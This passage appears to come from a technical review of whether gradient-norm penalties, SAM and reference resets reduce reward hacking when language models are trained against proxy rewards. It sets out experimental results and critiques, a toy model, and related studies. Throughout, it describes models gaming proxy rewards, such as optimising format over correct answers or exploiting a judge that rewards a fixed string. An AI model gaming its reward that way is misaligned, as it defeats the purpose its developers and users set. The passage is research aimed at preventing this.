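This is the most direct evidence that flatness and accuracy go together, but it comes from comparing different times in training, and many quantities settle as training converges. The Bradley–Terry loss also depends on how different the two answers in a pair are. If their scores are equal, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, however good the reward model is. The propositions concern the excess over the loss of the true reward, which the experiment did not isolate.

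Compared with a fixed KL penalty, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for Pythia 1B. They also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but not Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.5 per cent without resets and 82.0 with them).

In theory, k rounds of training with penalty strength β have the same optimum as one round with strength β/k. In practice, training with a weaker fixed penalty reached a similar proxy reward but a lower true reward than training in several rounds. Gradually lowering β closed only part of the gap. The result therefore depends on the path of training, and Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit gradient regularisation.

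It is doubtful that resets work through implicit gradient regularisation. With plain gradient descent, Ackermann and colleagues' learning rate of 0.000003 would give an implicit penalty of only γ = 0.0000015. They used Adam with its usual settings, for which Cattaneo and colleagues predict a reward for large gradients instead. A simpler possibility is that the moving reference limits how far each round can stray from a policy that already works, a reason Ackermann and colleagues give when they discuss the gradually weakened penalty. In an earlier abstract, under the title *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they wrote that resets "implicitly use" gradient regularisation, but in the published abstract they claim only that resets find flatter regions.

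### The explicit penalty

For the explicit penalty, they drop the KL term and use the uphill finite difference with an ascent step ε of 0.001. Their formula for the gradient of ‖∇L‖² omits a factor of two, and they use γ in three inconsistent ways. If the penalised loss is written as L + (γ/2)‖∇L‖², this γ is twice theirs according to their stated objective, half theirs according to their update formula, and equal to theirs according to their pseudocode. The values of γ here follow the pseudocode.

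In the mathematics experiments γ was also 0.001, so the update was the same as unnormalised SAM. In the experiments with reward models γ was larger. For a 1.5B model, for example, it was 0.03, so the update was the ordinary gradient plus 30 times the difference between the uphill gradient and the ordinary one.

The reward-model experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the final answers, so its preferences serve as the true reward. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer.

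| Training of Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty beats the KL penalty by 1.6 points for the two smaller models and 6.4 for the largest. Tuning does not explain the 3B result, because only one value of γ was tried, compared with two of β. The whole procedure was repeated three times for the 1.5B model only. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, but each method's results varied by more than 10 points between repetitions. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4 per cent to the gradient penalty's 40.2, which fits the claim that the penalty helps most when the proxy is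 poor.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so the true accuracy is easy to check. The next table gives accuracy on test problems in per cent. The judge was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had access to the correct solution.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
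| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained without regularisation against a judge of its own size, the 1.5B model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The gradient penalty prevented this, but accuracy was still 8 points lower than with the same penalty and rule-based rewards. The 0.5B results are averages over three runs, and the 1.5B results come from single runs. The comparison with the KL penalty is less fair than on AlpacaFarm, because β was not tuned for these tasks. γ was not tuned either, but two learning rates were tried for the gradient penalty and for training without regularisation.

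The rule-based proxy reward scored correctness accurately, but it gave up to 3 points for format and only 2 for a correct answer. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model mainly learned to follow the format. With the gradient-norm penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the 1.5B model scored 46.3 per cent before training, 54.8 after ordinary training and 57.6 after training with the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues grouped the problems by how well the untrained model did on their category and level.

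| Initial accuracy (%) | Ordinary, step 250 | Ordinary, step 1,000 | Penalty, step 250 | Penalty, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 40–60 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Over 80 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

They interpret the ordinary run as a kind of reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on easy questions. But the reward for a correct answer was sound at every level of difficulty, and the largest fall was in the second-easiest group. Unstable training late in the run would produce a similar pattern.

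In the MATH experiments, the penalty made each step about 1 per cent longer. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 0.15 seconds with the penalty and 0.06 without it. The increase is small because the method reuses the same answers for both gradients. The penalty also let the 0.5B model reach the same result with the 1.5B judge in 84 minutes as it reached without the penalty under a 4B judge in 88 minutes.

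### Flatness or slower change

Ackermann and colleagues found that a stronger explicit gradient-norm penalty lowered the Bradley–Terry loss on the summarisation task, sometimes below its starting value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets achieved. This links the penalty to a more accurate proxy reward. However, they measured sharpness only in the run with resets, not in the runs with the explicit penalty, so flatness may not be the reason.

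A model with two answers shows another way in which the penalty could work. Suppose the policy gives the second answer a probability p = σ(xw), where w is a weight and x a fixed input, and that this answer earns d more than the other. Then dJ/dw = dx·p(1 − p), and with the penalty the weight climbs at the rate

J′(1 − γJ″), where J″ = dx²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

J″ is positive while p is below one half, so the penalty slows the model in learning to give an answer with a higher reward more often while that answer is still rare. With d = 1, x = 10 and γ = 0.1, the weight increases 10 per cent more slowly when p is 1 per cent and 96 per cent more slowly when p is 21 per cent. When p is above one half, the penalty speeds up the change.

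The formula does not depend on whether the higher-reward answer is correct. The penalty holds back a hack more than an honest improvement only if dx² is larger for the hack, either because the hack earns more reward or because it is more sensitive to the weights. The case for the penalty depends on this condition, and the two propositions do not show whether it holds.

Some results count against the idea that the penalty merely slows training. On AlpacaFarm, the penalised 1.5B runs used a higher learning rate than the KL runs (0.000005 compared with 0.000003) and reached their best point sooner in all three repetitions, in one case after 8.5 minutes rather than 41.1. The penalty also raised accuracy with rule-based rewards, which left little room for reward hacking. The penalty could still slow the spread of particular answers while speeding up learning overall.

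Two ablations show how sensitive the method is to implementation choices. In theory, the second gradient needs new answers sampled from the uphill policy, or a reweighting of the old ones. On the summarisation task with Pythia 1B, reusing the old answers without correction scored 58.4 per cent at its best setting, reweighting them scored 54.6 and sampling new answers scored 53.0. Sampling new answers is closest to the theory but scored worst, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to noisier gradients. They perturb only the transformer blocks, and perturbing every weight lowered the best score to 53.6. Each figure comes from one random seed. If these scores are comparable with the earlier win rates on the same task and model, the explicit penalty did worse than a tuned KL penalty (62.2) and much worse than resets (78.1).

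Li and colleagues show that the learning rate alone can determine whether reward hacking grows during training. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 multiplication questions, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong string per question. Before training, about 13 per cent of the probability the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong strings. When all the questions shared the same wrong string, training with Adam raised the wrong strings' share by 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 60 at 0.003. When each question had its own wrong string, the share fell by about 10 points at both rates and rose only at higher rates.

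Their explanation does not involve flatness. An update that makes a string more likely on one question makes it more likely on others, because all the questions share the same weights. When each question had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many questions shared a string. With separate wrong strings, a strong KL penalty reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it stopped training from removing the hacks the model started with. They regard this as compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' findings, but did not test a gradient penalty.

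### Other evidence on flat rewards

No independent group appears to have repeated the language-model experiments, which used models with up to 3 billion weights. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model and from related methods.

Lee and Yoon trained simulated robots with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with PPO plus SAM. SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 15,193 to 276 for one robot and from 131 to 81 for another. They then added random noise to the rewards during training and tested the robots without it. For the first robot, the noise reduced plain PPO's reward by 1,132 points and the SAM version's by 540. SAM also lost less on the other two robots. But this noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change which policy is best, whereas reward hacking exploits errors that are consistently in the same direction.

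Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied systematic errors in image generators. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its score from one reward model and measured how far the reward fell when the image changed slightly. During training, this sharpness correlated at −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores from two other preference models. Their remedy computes the reward after a small harmful change to both the image and the generator's weights, and the change to the weights is SAM. Each change reduced hacking by itself, and the two together worked best. For one training method, the remedy raised the score from the reward model used in training from 25.1 to 29.6, and it also raised both independent scores. This is the best support outside language models for the claim that hacks occur in sharp regions. However, these generators are trained on the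 gradient of the reward model itself, which an adversarial attack also uses, whereas a language model is trained only on scores for the answers it samples.

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied SAM when training language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They wanted more varied answers and did not test wrong rewards. With SAM, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right rose, while accuracy on single attempts held steady. In their analysis, SAM slows the growth of the most likely correct answers relative to rarer correct ones, so here too the benefit may come from how quickly some answers become dominant.

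In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models without gradients. Their method adds random noise to the weights many times, scores each noisy model, and moves the weights towards the better ones. It therefore increases the average reward over noisy weights, which directly favours flat maxima. They report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. In one task the reward depended only on how short the answer was, and the method seldom produced the very short non-answers that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

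In a LessWrong discussion of that work, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, one commenter agreed that averaging over noise should favour wider basins, but saw no reason why hacks should be more brittle than honest solutions, since a hack is just another way to get a high reward. The commenter suggested measuring the reward around known hacks. That measurement is also missing for the gradient penalty.

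### Flat but wrong maxima

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could lead training to a flat maximum where the proxy reward is wrong. The penalty could then cause reward hacking, and the low gradient norm would be a misleading sign that there was none. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy with such maxima.

An error in the reward can create a maximum that is almost perfectly flat. Suppose a judge gives full marks to one fixed string whatever the question. A policy that always produces the string earns the maximum reward, and small changes to its weights do not alter its output. In the two-answer model, where p is the probability of the hacked answer, dJ/dw falls from 2.5 when p is one half to 0.01 when p is 99.9 per cent. The penalty can therefore hinder the policy from learning the hack, but it almost disappears once the policy has learned it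 and does not push the policy to unlearn it.

Flat regions can also contain both honest and dishonest policies. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a trained network and move its weights in directions of almost zero curvature, correcting course whenever performance begins to drift. They can also steer the search towards a chosen property. This uncovered a reward-hacking strategy in a small grid world designed for AI safety research, and a different behaviour with a similar reward in a separate navigation task. The agents were small and ordinary training would not follow such a steered path, so the result does not show how often training ends at a hack. But if low curvature connects an honest policy to a hack that gets about as much reward, a penalty based on the proxy's gradient would do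 little to steer training towards the honest one.
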